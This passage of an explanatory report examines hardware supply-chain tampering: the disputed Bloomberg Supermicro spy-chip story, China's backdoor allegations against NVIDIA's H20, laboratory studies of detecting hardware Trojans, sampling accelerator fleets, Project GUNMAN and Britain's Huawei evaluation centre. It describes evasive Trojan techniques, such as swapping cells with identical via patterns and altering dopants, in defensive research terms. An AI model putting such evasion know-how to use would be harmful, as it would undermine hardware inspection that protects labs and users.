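| Amazon learned of malicious chips in Elemental's servers around the time it bought the company in 2015 | An outside firm reviewed Elemental's security for Amazon and reported no altered hardware | The firm's report, which Amazon says Bloomberg never saw |
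| Amazon found more chips in a Beijing data centre and sold the site to get rid of them | It found none. Its partner Sinnet had always owned the site, and new Chinese rules required Amazon to transfer the equipment | Ownership and transfer documents |
| Apple found chips in 2015 and told the FBI | It found none and never contacted the FBI about such an incident | Apple's internal files and the FBI's |
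| Apple kept data from Topsy, a company it had bought, on about 7,000 Supermicro servers | The number was about 2,000, and none had a malicious chip | Purchase and installation records |

The security chief of Amazon's cloud business replied to the report in AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article*. Apple (2018) said that it was under no gag order. Its best guess was that Bloomberg's sources had confused the story with a 2016 incident, when Apple found an infected driver on a single Supermicro server in one of its laboratories and concluded that the infection was accidental. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, said in an interview quoted in ITPro Today's *Apple, AWS CEOs Say Bloomberg Should Retract the Spy Chip Story* that staff had searched emails and data-centre, financial and shipment records. According to Gizmodo, an Apple security engineer complained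 that nobody had given the team a chip, a motherboard or an email to examine. Supermicro (2018) said that it had never found a malicious chip and that no customer had ever told it of one.

These denials are strong evidence that Apple and Amazon did not find any chips. Both companies would know if they had, lying in such detail would carry a large legal risk, and Apple repeated its denial in a letter to Congress. The denials are much weaker evidence that no chips existed. Apple says it inspects servers for vulnerabilities and updates their firmware before using them, but both steps could miss an extra part on the board. Still, the supposed discoveries at Apple and Amazon were the main reason to believe the chips existed, and if there were no discoveries, little other evidence remains.

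Two governments sided with the companies within days. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) said it had "no reason to doubt" their statements, according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said much the same about Apple's and Amazon's assessments and asked anyone with credible intelligence to come forward, City A.M.'s *UK cyber security agency backs Apple and Amazon’s denials* reports. Neither agency said it had examined any hardware. DHS may not have been in a position to know, since ITPro Today's *U.S. Agency Backs Tech Firms Denying China Hacked Their Systems* cites several people who said it might have no part in FBI counter-intelligence inquiries of this sort.

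Officials who were better placed to know commented later. Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, said "we've seen no evidence" that anyone had manipulated Supermicro's products. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told officials to be careful what they read, which falls well short of a denial. The NSA said it was "befuddled". Supermicro (2021) collected these remarks in its own defence, so they may leave out less favourable ones, but no US official has publicly confirmed the story.

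### What the outside audit examined

In October 2018 Supermicro commissioned an investigations firm to test its motherboards. On 11 December it told customers that the firm had found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware" (Supermicro, 2018). A person familiar with the work told Reuters that the firm was Nardello & Co (Menn, 2018, *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*).

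The investigators tested a sample of boards, including the type pictured in Bloomberg's article, boards in current production, and versions that Supermicro had sold to Apple and Amazon. They also examined software and design files, and found no unauthorised components and no outgoing signals. The inspection could test Bloomberg's claim because a board with a chip added at the factory would differ from Supermicro's design, and investigators could have found the difference by comparing the two.

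The audit had limits, though. Menn's source described versions of the boards sold to Apple and Amazon, which may not have been boards used in those companies' data centres. Supermicro called the sample representative but did not give its size in the letter. If one board in 100 carried an implant, investigators would have needed about 300 randomly chosen boards for a 95% chance of including one. If the attackers had altered only boards meant for Elemental's servers, no sample of other boards, however large, would have included an implant. A dormant implant would also have sent no signals during the tests.

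The audit was also unlikely to reveal an attacker inside Supermicro who had changed the design files, because the board would then match the files. Supermicro answers that no employee, team or contractor has unrestricted access to a complete board design. In its *CEO letter*, the company also argued that an outsider would not know the design well enough to make a chip that worked with its BMC. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher in Berkeley, took a different view in an article that CyberScoop quotes. He thought that an added chip would need very few connections to interfere with the BMC, and called the attack "plausible".

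Supermicro also chose and presumably paid the investigators, and published only a summary, although customers could ask for more detail. None of this suggests the result is wrong. The investigators' finding makes tampering on the scale Bloomberg described less likely, but does little to rule out a handful of altered boards.

### Why most specialists doubt the story

Bruce Schneier's *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (Schneier on Security, 2018) contains the sceptics' two main arguments. He accepted that the attack was plausible, but thought that if someone had put malicious chips on motherboards in bulk, the public would already have seen a photograph of one. He also noted that there are easier and less conspicuous ways to put a back door in networking equipment.

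The missing chip is the more telling of the two because of the scale of the claim. *The China SuperMicro Hack* (Weaver, 2018) describes the alleged operation as bulk sabotage that corrupted thousands of servers. Supermicro's customers could open their machines and look, and after October 2018 thousands of engineers had a motive to do so, since finding a chip could have made any of them famous. Nobody has publicly produced one in eight years. The lack of a chip would be much weaker evidence against the claim if it had been about ten servers in one ministry, whose owners might never have looked or might have kept quiet.

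Altering firmware is easier than adding a hardware implant and leaves no extra part to photograph. Attackers also have many openings. Supermicro's BMC firmware has had serious flaws, and TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* describes more than a dozen new ones that researchers disclosed in August 2026 in controllers from Supermicro and other makers. The NSA had firmware tools too, but still considered hardware implants such as IRONCHEF worthwhile, at least for selected shipments. This makes a small operation with hardware implants easy to believe, but a bulk one less so.

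### The case for keeping the question open

Security researchers have since built demonstration implants of the general kind that Bloomberg described. These show that such an attack is physically possible, which few specialists had denied. They do not help to choose between Bloomberg and its critics, because the attack would look feasible whether the story was true or had been mistakenly built from an expert's realistic example. Fitzpatrick complained that the story matched his example too well.

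The same two reporters published a follow-up in February 2021 that gave better reasons for an open mind. According to DCD's summary, it alleged that in 2010 the US Department of Defense found thousands of its servers sending network data to China and blamed Supermicro motherboards. It also alleged that Intel had a similar incident in 2014, and that the FBI began an investigation in 2012 and monitored a small group of Supermicro's employees. Bloomberg did not accuse Supermicro of wrongdoing. The theory was that Chinese agents had infiltrated the company or one of its manufacturers.

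Some sources for Bloomberg's follow-up article spoke on the record, including a former chief information officer of NASA. A security executive who had worked at Cisco and Microsoft said that the US Air Force had briefed him about an added chip, and that "it was architected onto the final device". But he was repeating what officials had told him, and he would not say which company employed him at the time. Matt Tait, a security researcher at the University of Texas, objected that the whole article rested on third- and fourth-hand sources. Hackett (2021) reported in Fortune, in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, that Tait said the reporters should publish any documents they had.

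The follow-up also explained the silence by claiming that US officials had left many suspect servers alone so that China would not realise they knew. Governments do behave like this, and it might explain why the Pentagon never displayed a chip, but it cannot explain why private companies with no such orders found nothing.

In its reply, Supermicro conceded that an Intel employee had "many years ago" raised a question that it could not verify, and said it had taken precautions anyway. It also said that it had long since replaced the update site mentioned in Bloomberg's article with a more secure one. The NSA told Bloomberg that it could not confirm that the alleged incident or the response to it had happened. Hackett noted that the reporters did not try to support their earlier claims about Apple and Amazon, mentioning the two companies only to say that they had called for retractions. He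 thought that some sort of espionage might have taken place, but that nobody could say what.

As of the end of 2026, Bloomberg has not retracted either article, Supermicro has not changed its denial, and the outcome of any FBI inquiry is not public. The claim that Apple and Amazon discovered spy chips is probably false. The story may have grown out of a smaller incident, perhaps involving firmware or a compromised update, but the public evidence is too thin to support a stronger claim. DCD reports that Supermicro nevertheless moved manufacturing out of China because customers were worried.

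Associated Press' *Taiwan Charges 9 Over Illegal AI Server Exports to China* (2026) reports charges against nine people, including two from Supermicro and one from NVIDIA, over the alleged illegal export of Supermicro AI servers to China. The charges do not involve implants.

### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

The H20 is a slimmed-down accelerator that NVIDIA designed for sale in China under US export controls. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the chip (Fortune, 2025). The regulator also told the company to hand over proof, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

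The regulator's statement, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, has two supporting points. US lawmakers had called for exported chips to include tracking functions, and unnamed American AI experts had said that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was "already mature". The first is true, but a proposal for future chips is not evidence about chips already on sale. The second would show at most that NVIDIA could build such technology and, like the demonstration implants, would not show that anyone had installed it. heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, a German report, cited no known confirmation and could not identify the experts.

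NVIDIA denied the allegations. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which NVIDIA published that August, addresses American politicians as much as Chinese regulators, since it also argues against proposals to require remote shutdown in future chips. NVIDIA argues that criminals would eventually use any back door too. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the NSA introduced in 1993, and in which researchers found fundamental flaws. This is a good argument that NVIDIA would be foolish to install a back door. The company also has a strong commercial reason not to, because foreign customers would leave if anyone found one, but neither reason establishes whether its chips contain one.

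Both sides had motives that make their claims hard to accept on trust. Washington had only recently reversed what amounted to a ban on H20 sales, and Beijing wanted Chinese firms to buy Chinese chips. Within two weeks of the summons, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. That emphasis is equally consistent with a real fear of spying and with industrial policy, since government work is where Beijing can most easily insist on domestic suppliers. In September a Chinese regulator also found that NVIDIA had violated antitrust law. Kahn's *China says Nvidia violated antitrust laws as it ratchets up pressure* (2025) linked that separate matter to trade talks with the United States.

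The regulator is not known to have published any finding about the H20. By July 2026 Beijing was reportedly ready to allow limited purchases of the H200, a more powerful NVIDIA chip. Analysts told Feng (2026, *Game-changer?*) that the aim was to ease a temporary shortage of computing power for training while China continued to work towards self-sufficiency. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under case-by-case import licences, according to James (2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). US licences are thought to allow each company to buy up to 100,000 of the chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China.

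The licences are weak evidence that the regulator found no back door in the H20, since a government that had found one would have good reason to keep the chip's successor out of two of its largest technology companies. But the regulator may have decided that the risk was acceptable for two commercial firms, or have found something and not disclosed it.

By November 2026 NVIDIA was also under pressure from Washington. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) that after the company's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent demanded to know who had overseen its compliance with export rules on sales to China. NVIDIA's board had by then taken direct charge of export compliance. Beijing had suspected NVIDIA of helping Washington watch the company's Chinese customers, and Washington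 now suspects it of having been too lax about selling to them, but neither suspicion is evidence about the H20's circuitry.

### Why a tour of a data centre would not help

Suppose NVIDIA let neutral inspectors record all the traffic at a data centre full of H20s for a month, and they saw nothing suspicious. China could reply that a remote shutdown function does nothing until somebody sends the command, and that nobody would send it while inspectors were there. The inspectors would expect the same result whether or not the back door existed, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. China could also object that NVIDIA had picked the chips. A fairer test would draw them at random from deliveries to Chinese buyers.

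An accuser would also struggle to prove its case by showing inspectors its own data centre. If Chinese officials showed them an H20 server that was contacting an unknown address, NVIDIA could say that someone had altered the machine after delivery, or that the traffic came from other software. The officials could not disprove this with the server alone, because it had been in Chinese hands since it arrived. A Supermicro board with an extra chip would raise the same doubt. Even an undisputed implant would not show who installed it, since the NSA's interdictions showed that implants can be added in transit.

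The two sides might also disagree about what counts as a back door. NVIDIA says it offers diagnostic, monitoring and bug-reporting software that customers use with their knowledge and consent. Whether a message to NVIDIA is a service or a back door then depends on what the customer agreed to in a contract, which an inspection of the server would not show. A chip that accepts new firmware with NVIDIA's signature could also behave differently after the next update, so NVIDIA could add a hidden function later even if the chip has none today.

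An accusation about a mass-produced chip is easier to test in other countries because laboratories there can buy the same chip. If every H20 has a back door, China could publish a procedure for triggering it, and if laboratories elsewhere could all reproduce the result, that would settle the question against NVIDIA. NVIDIA can't disprove the accusation in the same way, because however many laboratories failed to trigger a back door, they might not have found the right command. It could let specialists compare the chip with its design, using tests that can expose an added circuit, but it would have to show outsiders some of its most valuable secrets. The outsiders who most need convincing work for a government that wants Chinese companies to build a competing chip.

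## Laboratory experiments on finding malicious circuits

If NVIDIA let specialists compare an H20 with its design, they would be looking for a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuitry made during design or manufacture. Researchers have practised this search since about 2008, mostly on Trojans that they or their colleagues had made. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice. The experiments can therefore show only how well a search finds the kinds of Trojan that researchers have thought of.

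Designers build most of a digital chip from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple logical operation. They put filler cells, which perform no logic, in the gaps and send the factory a file that gives the position of every cell and wire. An attacker who wants to disturb the layout as little as possible can replace a filler with a working cell, or swap one cell for another of the same size.

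Testers can search a finished chip for malicious circuits, or Trojans, by giving it inputs and checking the outputs, but a Trojan may activate only on an input that nobody tries. They can also compare the chip's power use, timing or heat with those of a clean reference copy. According to Becker and colleagues, these comparisons typically detect a Trojan only if it makes up at least 0.01% to 0.1% of the design. The most direct method is to strip the chip down, photograph its circuitry with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design file.

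### Forty altered cells among 3.4 million

Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested the photographic method on four chips. Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research, and a commercial factory made them using four generations of manufacturing process, from 90 nanometres (nm) down to 28 nm. Smaller numbers generally mean smaller features and a newer process. The processors in today's AI accelerators are several generations newer than 28 nm.

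Some of the researchers played the attackers and the others searched for the changes. The attackers could not alter finished chips, so they changed the design files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. They made ten changes at random positions in each chip's file. In four places they replaced a working cell with a filler, and in six they replaced it with a different working cell. The searchers did not know what the changes were or where they had been made. Across the four chips, 40 of 3,410,580 cells differed from the files, or about one in 85,000.

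The searchers ground and etched each chip away from the back until the lowest layer was visible, then took several thousand pictures of it. Their software joined the pictures, lined them up with the design file and cropped out an image of every cell. To find added cells, it checked for vias, the tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots, in places where the file listed a filler cell. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with another that had the same label.

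| Generation | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. It also had 517 false alarms, 161 of them caused by dust or debris. Only about one in 15 flagged cells was a real change, but a person can check all 554 by eye fairly quickly.

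### What the searchers had

The searchers in effect had the true design, because the doctored file stood in for it and the chip stood in for a tampered copy. Inspectors at an AI lab would have to get the design file from the chip company, though they may not need all of it. *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, the public record of the test data, describes a stripped-down design file containing only each cell's outline and an anonymous label, which the software used to line up and sort the cells. A chip company could share a file like that without revealing the wiring. The file would reveal the layout, but anyone who buys the chip and has a good microscope can already see that.

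The searchers could also destroy the chips they examined. Steffen Becker, a member of the Bochum team (and not the Becker of the 2013 paper), told COMPAMED, a medical-technology trade fair, that the method's decisive disadvantage is that nobody can use a chip after the test, so it can find Trojans but cannot supply chips guaranteed to be free of them. He thought that checking a few random chips from a production batch could make a Trojan in the batch very unlikely, but that the expense was justified only where there was already a concrete suspicion.

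Time would be a bigger obstacle with an AI accelerator. The team took about 36 hours to photograph just under one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. At that pace, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph an 800-square-millimetre processor, which is roughly the size of the largest ones. Using several microscopes would shorten this, but finer circuitry would probably lengthen it. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000 false alarms, far too many to check by eye.

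X-ray imaging might eventually let inspectors examine chips without destroying them. *X-ray Tomography of a Data Processing Chip at 4 nm Resolution* (Diaz, 2024) contains data from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, where a particle accelerator produces very intense X-rays. High-resolution X-ray imaging of this kind still requires such a machine, so inspectors could not do it in an ordinary lab.

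### Cells that look the same

The three misses could have been due to blurred pictures, which a better microscope would fix, or to cells that really do look alike. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used the published pictures to find out which. Their software represents each type of cell by its pattern of vias, which it works out from about 50 examples so that dust and noise largely cancel out. It flags a cell if another type's pattern fits it better than that of its labeled type.

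This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first search had missed. On the 28 nm chip, it also cut the false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91. On the 65 nm chip, these false alarms rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software misidentified bright spots in the pictures as vias.

But Dorschel and colleagues also found pairs of cell types with different functions but identical via patterns. There were five at 28 nm, one each at 90 and 40 nm, and none at 65 nm, though some there came close. Most consisted of a cell and its logical opposite. The attackers in the 2023 test chose their replacements at random and happened not to use any of these pairs. A knowledgeable attacker would use them on purpose, and a search of this kind would then find nothing. The detection rates in both studies are therefore probably higher than they would be against a competent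 attacker.

Dorschel and colleagues also altered the design files of a small open-source processor, without manufacturing it. Swapping two or three cells was enough to make the processor treat every program as if it had full privileges. Someone would eventually notice, because ordinary programs could do things they should be barred from doing. A Trojan that stayed dormant until triggered would have needed more changes, which would give searchers more to find.

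The researchers conclude that better microscopes alone will not solve the problem, which they expect to grow as features shrink. One remedy is to design chips without the nine types of cell in the five identical pairs. In their 28 nm design, this increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer look like the one it replaced. The chip's designer has to take this precaution before manufacture, so inspectors can only ask whether it was taken.

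### Changes smaller than a cell

Becker and colleagues had shown in 2013 that an attacker could alter a chip without swapping any cells, by changing the dopants in a few existing transistors. Dopants are traces of other elements that chipmakers add to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. The change added no transistors or wires and left the visible layers as designed. The researchers tried it on a design derived from the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Anyone who knew about the change could have guessed the generator's output and any encryption keys based on it. The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test and NIST's statistical tests for randomness.

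The result also weakens tests that compare a chip's power use or timing with those of a clean reference copy. If testers cannot tell an altered chip from a clean one, they cannot certify any chip as clean to use as the reference.

Becker and colleagues thought special equipment might reveal such changes but was impractical for searching millions of transistors. In 2014, other researchers reported a way to make dopants visible under an electron microscope. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using this method for chips important enough to justify the cost, though they expect images of that quality to be expensive and hard to obtain across a whole chip.

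*A2* (2016), by Yang, Hicks and colleagues at the University of Michigan, starts from a dilemma for the attacker. A Trojan that stays dormant during tests normally needs extra circuitry, which makes it large enough to see. Without that circuitry it can be tiny, but it is always active, so tests can catch it. The Michigan Trojan avoids both problems by using analog effects, meaning continuously varying electrical quantities, instead of ordinary digital logic. The team built this back door into a chip. Until then, according to Communications of the ACM, the danger had been theoretical.

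As a defence against A2, Hou, He and colleagues (2018), in *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness*, put a detector on the chip, and *T-TER* (2019) proposes wiring that would show signs of tampering. Designers have to include either defence before manufacture, so neither helps with an accelerator that a lab already owns. A factory that can alter a chip may also be able to alter the detector, as Becker and colleagues had pointed out about detection circuits in general.

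Designers can also leave an attacker less room, but a contest described in the 2025 paper *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* suggests that this is hard to do completely. Four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, hardened layouts for a 7 nm process while three specialists tried to insert Trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts kept some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

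### AI tools that check the design

All of these searches assume that the original design was free of Trojans and that somebody tampered with it later. A Trojan can also be in the design itself, for instance in a block of circuitry bought from another company. *VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant for engineers who check designs before manufacture.

In their demonstration, a user uploaded the code for a small encryption block from an outside supplier and asked for a security check. The assistant ran standard design tools and found seven one-bit storage elements that the block did not need. It then showed by simulation that a certain three-byte sequence made the block leak the secret key, one bit at a time, through a status light. On its third attempt, it also produced a formal proof that the leak was possible.

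This is an easy case, because the researchers had planted the Trojan themselves and the code contained signals with names such as "trojan_armed". A real saboteur would choose less revealing names and hide the Trojan in a far larger design. The headline figure of 87.73% is the share of factual claims that a human expert judged correct in the assistant's answers to 40 questions about hardware security, not a detection rate. Newer AI models would probably read the code better than the ones Saha and colleagues used, but the test did not measure how often an assistant would find a disguised Trojan.

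The demonstration does show how much easier the search is when the inspector has the design. The assistant could read the trigger in the code, but someone with only the finished chip would have to guess. Random inputs have about a one in 17 million chance of setting off this Trojan in each clock cycle, so a chip running a billion cycles a second would set it off within a fraction of a second. If the trigger were 16 bytes long instead of three, random testing would take far longer than the age of the universe.

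### Doing without a reference copy

Methods that need neither the design nor a clean chip would suit inspectors best. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes a test that records the electromagnetic signals of a finished chip and uses machine learning to find anomalies. *COVERT* (2026) is designed to trigger hidden Trojans in off-the-shelf hardware by provoking many different events inside the processor. In principle, inspectors could run tests like these at a data centre without destroying the hardware.

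Deciding what counts as abnormal is difficult. An undocumented diagnostic function could look like a Trojan, and a dormant Trojan might leave no sign. An alarm would be most useful for choosing which chips to take apart.

Other researchers try to reconstruct the circuit from images alone. *Genetic Algorithm-Assisted Golden-Free Standard Cell Library Extraction from SEM Images* (2025) reports a method that recognised 100% of the standard cells in an encryption circuit at 90 nm and 92.78% at 32 nm, with no prior description of the cells. Reconstructing the circuit also requires the netlist, the list of connections between cells. Cyberagentur's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a German government agency's study of supply chains, treats the layout and the netlist as separate stages of reverse engineering. Even a complete netlist would show what the chip does, but not whether its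 designer intended every part of it.

### Choosing chips from a fleet of 100,000

Destructive tests work only on a sample. Suppose a lab has 100,000 accelerators, someone has altered *K* of them, and inspectors choose *n* at random to take apart. Each altered unit has a chance of 1 − *n*/100,000 of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all of them do is approximately

(1 − *n*/100,000)^*K*

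Setting this to 5% gives the number that inspectors must take apart for a 95% chance of including at least one altered unit.

| Altered units in the fleet | Units to take apart |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 30 |
| 1,000 | about 300 |
| 100 | about 2,950 |
| 10 | about 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

The number of units to inspect depends almost entirely on how many the attacker altered, and someone who intercepts a shipment in transit may alter only a few. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, taking apart 2,950 accelerators would destroy $88.5 million of equipment. Taking apart 25,900 would destroy $777 million of equipment, more than a quarter of the fleet. Even if each accelerator were as small as the 28 nm test chip, photographing 2,950 of them would take one microscope about 12 years. The SL5 Standard has its own rule for sampling hardware.

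Altering only ten accelerators may also limit an attacker's access to a model. A large model is usually spread over many accelerators, each holding only part of the weights, so the ten altered units might never hold all the parts between them unless the lab often moves its work between machines.

The table assumes that inspectors recognise every altered unit they take apart. If they recognised only half, they would need to take apart about twice as many, or about 5,900 if 100 units were altered. That holds only if the misses are random, such as when a speck of dust hides the altered cell. If the attacker had used one of the identical pairs of cells, inspectors who relied on the same pictures could take apart all 100,000 accelerators without finding the alteration.

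### When the reference copy is altered too

If someone alters the design, or the masks the factory uses to print it, every chip has the change, so inspectors need to take apart only one. Whether they find the change depends on what they compare that chip with. Chips made with altered masks would match one another but differ from the designer's file. If an attacker changed the file on its way to the factory, the chips would match the factory's copy, and only a comparison with the designer's own copy would reveal the change.

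An attacker inside the design company could put the same malicious circuit in every chip, so comparing chips would not reveal it. Supermicro's audit left the same gap. To find such a circuit, someone would have to read the design, as VeriChat's users do. For an accelerator, that person would have to be one of the company's own engineers or an outsider it trusts.

One thorough examination of a mass-produced chip would serve every lab that buys it, so several companies or governments could share the cost of three years of microscope work. They would still have to examine each new model of accelerator, and the result would not cover units altered after leaving the factory.

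## Records of inspections that searched for supplier tampering

Two governments have searched equipment in use for tampering that happened before delivery, and have published much of what they learned. In 1984 the NSA shipped the electronic equipment of the US embassy in Moscow back to America to look for implants. Since 2010 a laboratory in Banbury, England, has examined products made by the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, with access to their source code.

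### Project GUNMAN

The embassy search began with a tip from an ally. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), the NSA's history of the operation, reports that the agency heard in August 1983 that another country had found a Soviet implant in its embassy's equipment. Maneki does not name the country, but Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher machines, identifies it as France, whose intelligence service had found the device in a teleprinter in Moscow that January.

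NSA analysts who examined the French find concluded that someone without technical training could install such a device quickly. They thought that all but the best-trained technicians would probably miss it, even if they took the machine apart. Making the parts had required a large, modern industry, so there were probably more of them. If the Soviet Union went to such lengths against a Western ally, the United States could expect the same.

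President Reagan approved the operation, code-named GUNMAN, in February 1984. The NSA would replace almost everything in the embassy that plugged into a wall socket and examine the old equipment at its headquarters in Maryland. Its technicians could search more thoroughly there, and there was less risk that the Soviets, who had a history of poisoning or otherwise injuring foreign technicians who looked for bugs, would find out and interfere. The ambassador learned of the plan from a handwritten note that the NSA's team delivered on arrival, and he told his staff they were getting an upgrade.

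The embassy had no central inventory, and the diagrams that the NSA obtained often did not match the machines that suppliers had delivered. A difference between a machine and its diagram was therefore poor evidence of tampering. The NSA's technicians X-rayed and dismantled every replacement item before it left America, which gave them a reference for checking it when it came back. About 10 tons of equipment went into the embassy and 11 tons came out. After the first day the Soviets switched off the lift, supposedly for maintenance, and the team carried most of the equipment by hand.

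About 25 people searched the returned equipment, often in trailers and six days a week. They looked over each item, X-rayed it and compared the image with a known standard. Many expected to find an implant in the cipher machines, so they examined those first. On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter and X-rayed the whole machine. The next morning his colleagues argued over whether he had found an implant, because some typewriters had a memory that could account for extra circuits. They decided he had because so many of the circuits were inside a metal bar that ran the length of the machine. He received a $5,000 bonus but said he had been lucky and could easily have missed the implant after looking at so many X-rays.

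Six of the 44 typewriters that the NSA took back to Maryland contained implants. Its engineers then trained staff from other agencies to search on site, and field inspections found seven more implants at the embassy and three at the consulate in Leningrad. Once inspectors knew what to look for, they therefore found ten of the 16 implants without sending the typewriters to Maryland.

The NSA moved 11 tons of equipment because it did not know which kind to suspect. Thirteen of the embassy's roughly 250 typewriters turned out to have implants. If the NSA had suspected typewriters from the start and taken 44 at random, it would have had about a 92% chance of including at least one with an implant. It would still have had to recognise the implant, and the technician's account suggests this was far from certain.

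### Why the earlier checks at the embassy failed

The first altered typewriter was shipped to Moscow in October 1976, nearly eight years before the discovery. American security teams inspected the embassy during that time, but much of their equipment dated from the 1950s. The implants transmitted in bursts too short for the older instruments to register, and the Soviets could switch them off remotely when a team was nearby. Maneki infers from the design that the Soviets knew how the American teams worked. Newer instruments might have picked up a signal, but only if someone was using an altered typewriter while the inspectors were listening on the right frequencies.

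The inspectors came close to finding the implants in 1978, when they discovered an antenna in the embassy's chimney but never worked out what it was for. That same year a technician examined some of the typewriters. He assumed that any alteration would involve the power supply, so he X-rayed only the motor and the parts that started it. Maneki explains that the implants ran on batteries at the time and left those parts unchanged. By her own dates, however, a mains-powered implant had been shipped to Moscow in November 1977, so the technician may not have examined that typewriter. His assumption was reasonable, since a power switch led to the discovery of the first implant in 1984, but a full X-ray of any typewriter containing an implant would have revealed it.

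The Soviets had also banned their own staff from using electric typewriters for classified work. The State Department did nothing to protect its typewriters, despite several such hints.

The FBI tried to establish when each altered typewriter had arrived and who had used it, but the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years. Soviet intelligence officers most likely installed the implants while Soviet customs had the typewriters, which a skilled technician could have done in half an hour. That makes GUNMAN a case of interdiction, and nothing in Maneki's history suggests that IBM was involved. Interdiction also made the search easier, because the NSA had unaltered typewriters for comparison.

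Maneki gives no total cost for GUNMAN. The searchers had used 10,000 sheets of Polaroid X-ray film by the time of the discovery, although Polaroid made only about 3,000 a year. In 1986 Congress provided $35 million to improve embassy security. Two years later the State Department built a facility to inspect and pack office equipment that would handle unencrypted text before sending it abroad. Checks after delivery could go out of date. For example, four of the altered typewriters were shipped to Moscow in January 1984, five months after the NSA heard of the French find.

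### Britain's Huawei centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government, which wanted to limit the risk of relying on a Chinese supplier for equipment in Britain's telephone and broadband networks. Huawei owns the centre and agrees its budget. The staff hold the same security clearance as British intelligence officers, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directs their work. An oversight board set up in 2014 includes government officials, telephone companies and Huawei. Ernst & Young checks each year whether the centre can act independently of Huawei's headquarters.

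The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and 39 in each of the next two years. It aimed to examine every relevant Huawei product in Britain at least once every two years. It completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and 42 in 2019. Its reports went to the National Cyber Security Centre, to the telephone companies that used the product and to Huawei, which was expected to fix the problems. In 2019 the centre delayed giving Huawei the full details of one vulnerability so that Britain could protect its networks first.

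This inspection went far deeper than any visit to a telephone company's premises could. But for most of its first decade, the centre could not show that the code it read was the code running in British networks.

### Binary equivalence

The centre's staff read Huawei's source code in Banbury, but telephone companies install binaries, the executable files that Huawei builds from that code in China. Binary equivalence means the centre can build a binary from the source code it holds and show that the result matches the installed one, apart from differences it can explain. Without binary equivalence, an inspector can approve clean source code while the network runs something else, as happened with Orion.

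The centre first tried to show binary equivalence in 2011 and failed. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* explains that Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British companies had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and had delivered it by the end of 2017. The centre therefore spent years reading incomplete code, even though Huawei had agreed to the inspection.

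Once the centre had the full code, it met a second obstacle because Huawei could not reliably build the same product twice. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes build machines cluttered with old files and out-of-date tools, some of which could produce different results from the same source code. The centre and Huawei had managed a repeatable build for one broadband product, but no British company could install that version because it was incompatible with the rest of their networks. The centre and the NCSC concluded that Huawei would do better to redesign its build process from scratch, which is the approach behind reproducible builds, the general remedy for this problem.

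By the end of 2019 the centre had verified binary equivalence for eight product builds. The board called this progress but described it as "a bespoke project", because Huawei had done the work specially for Britain instead of changing how it normally built software. Huawei also shipped different versions of the same product to different customers, so in 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four telephone companies.

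The board pointed out in 2019 that binary equivalence does not show that the software is secure or well made. Wheeler's compiler test has the same limit.

### How the board's assurance changed

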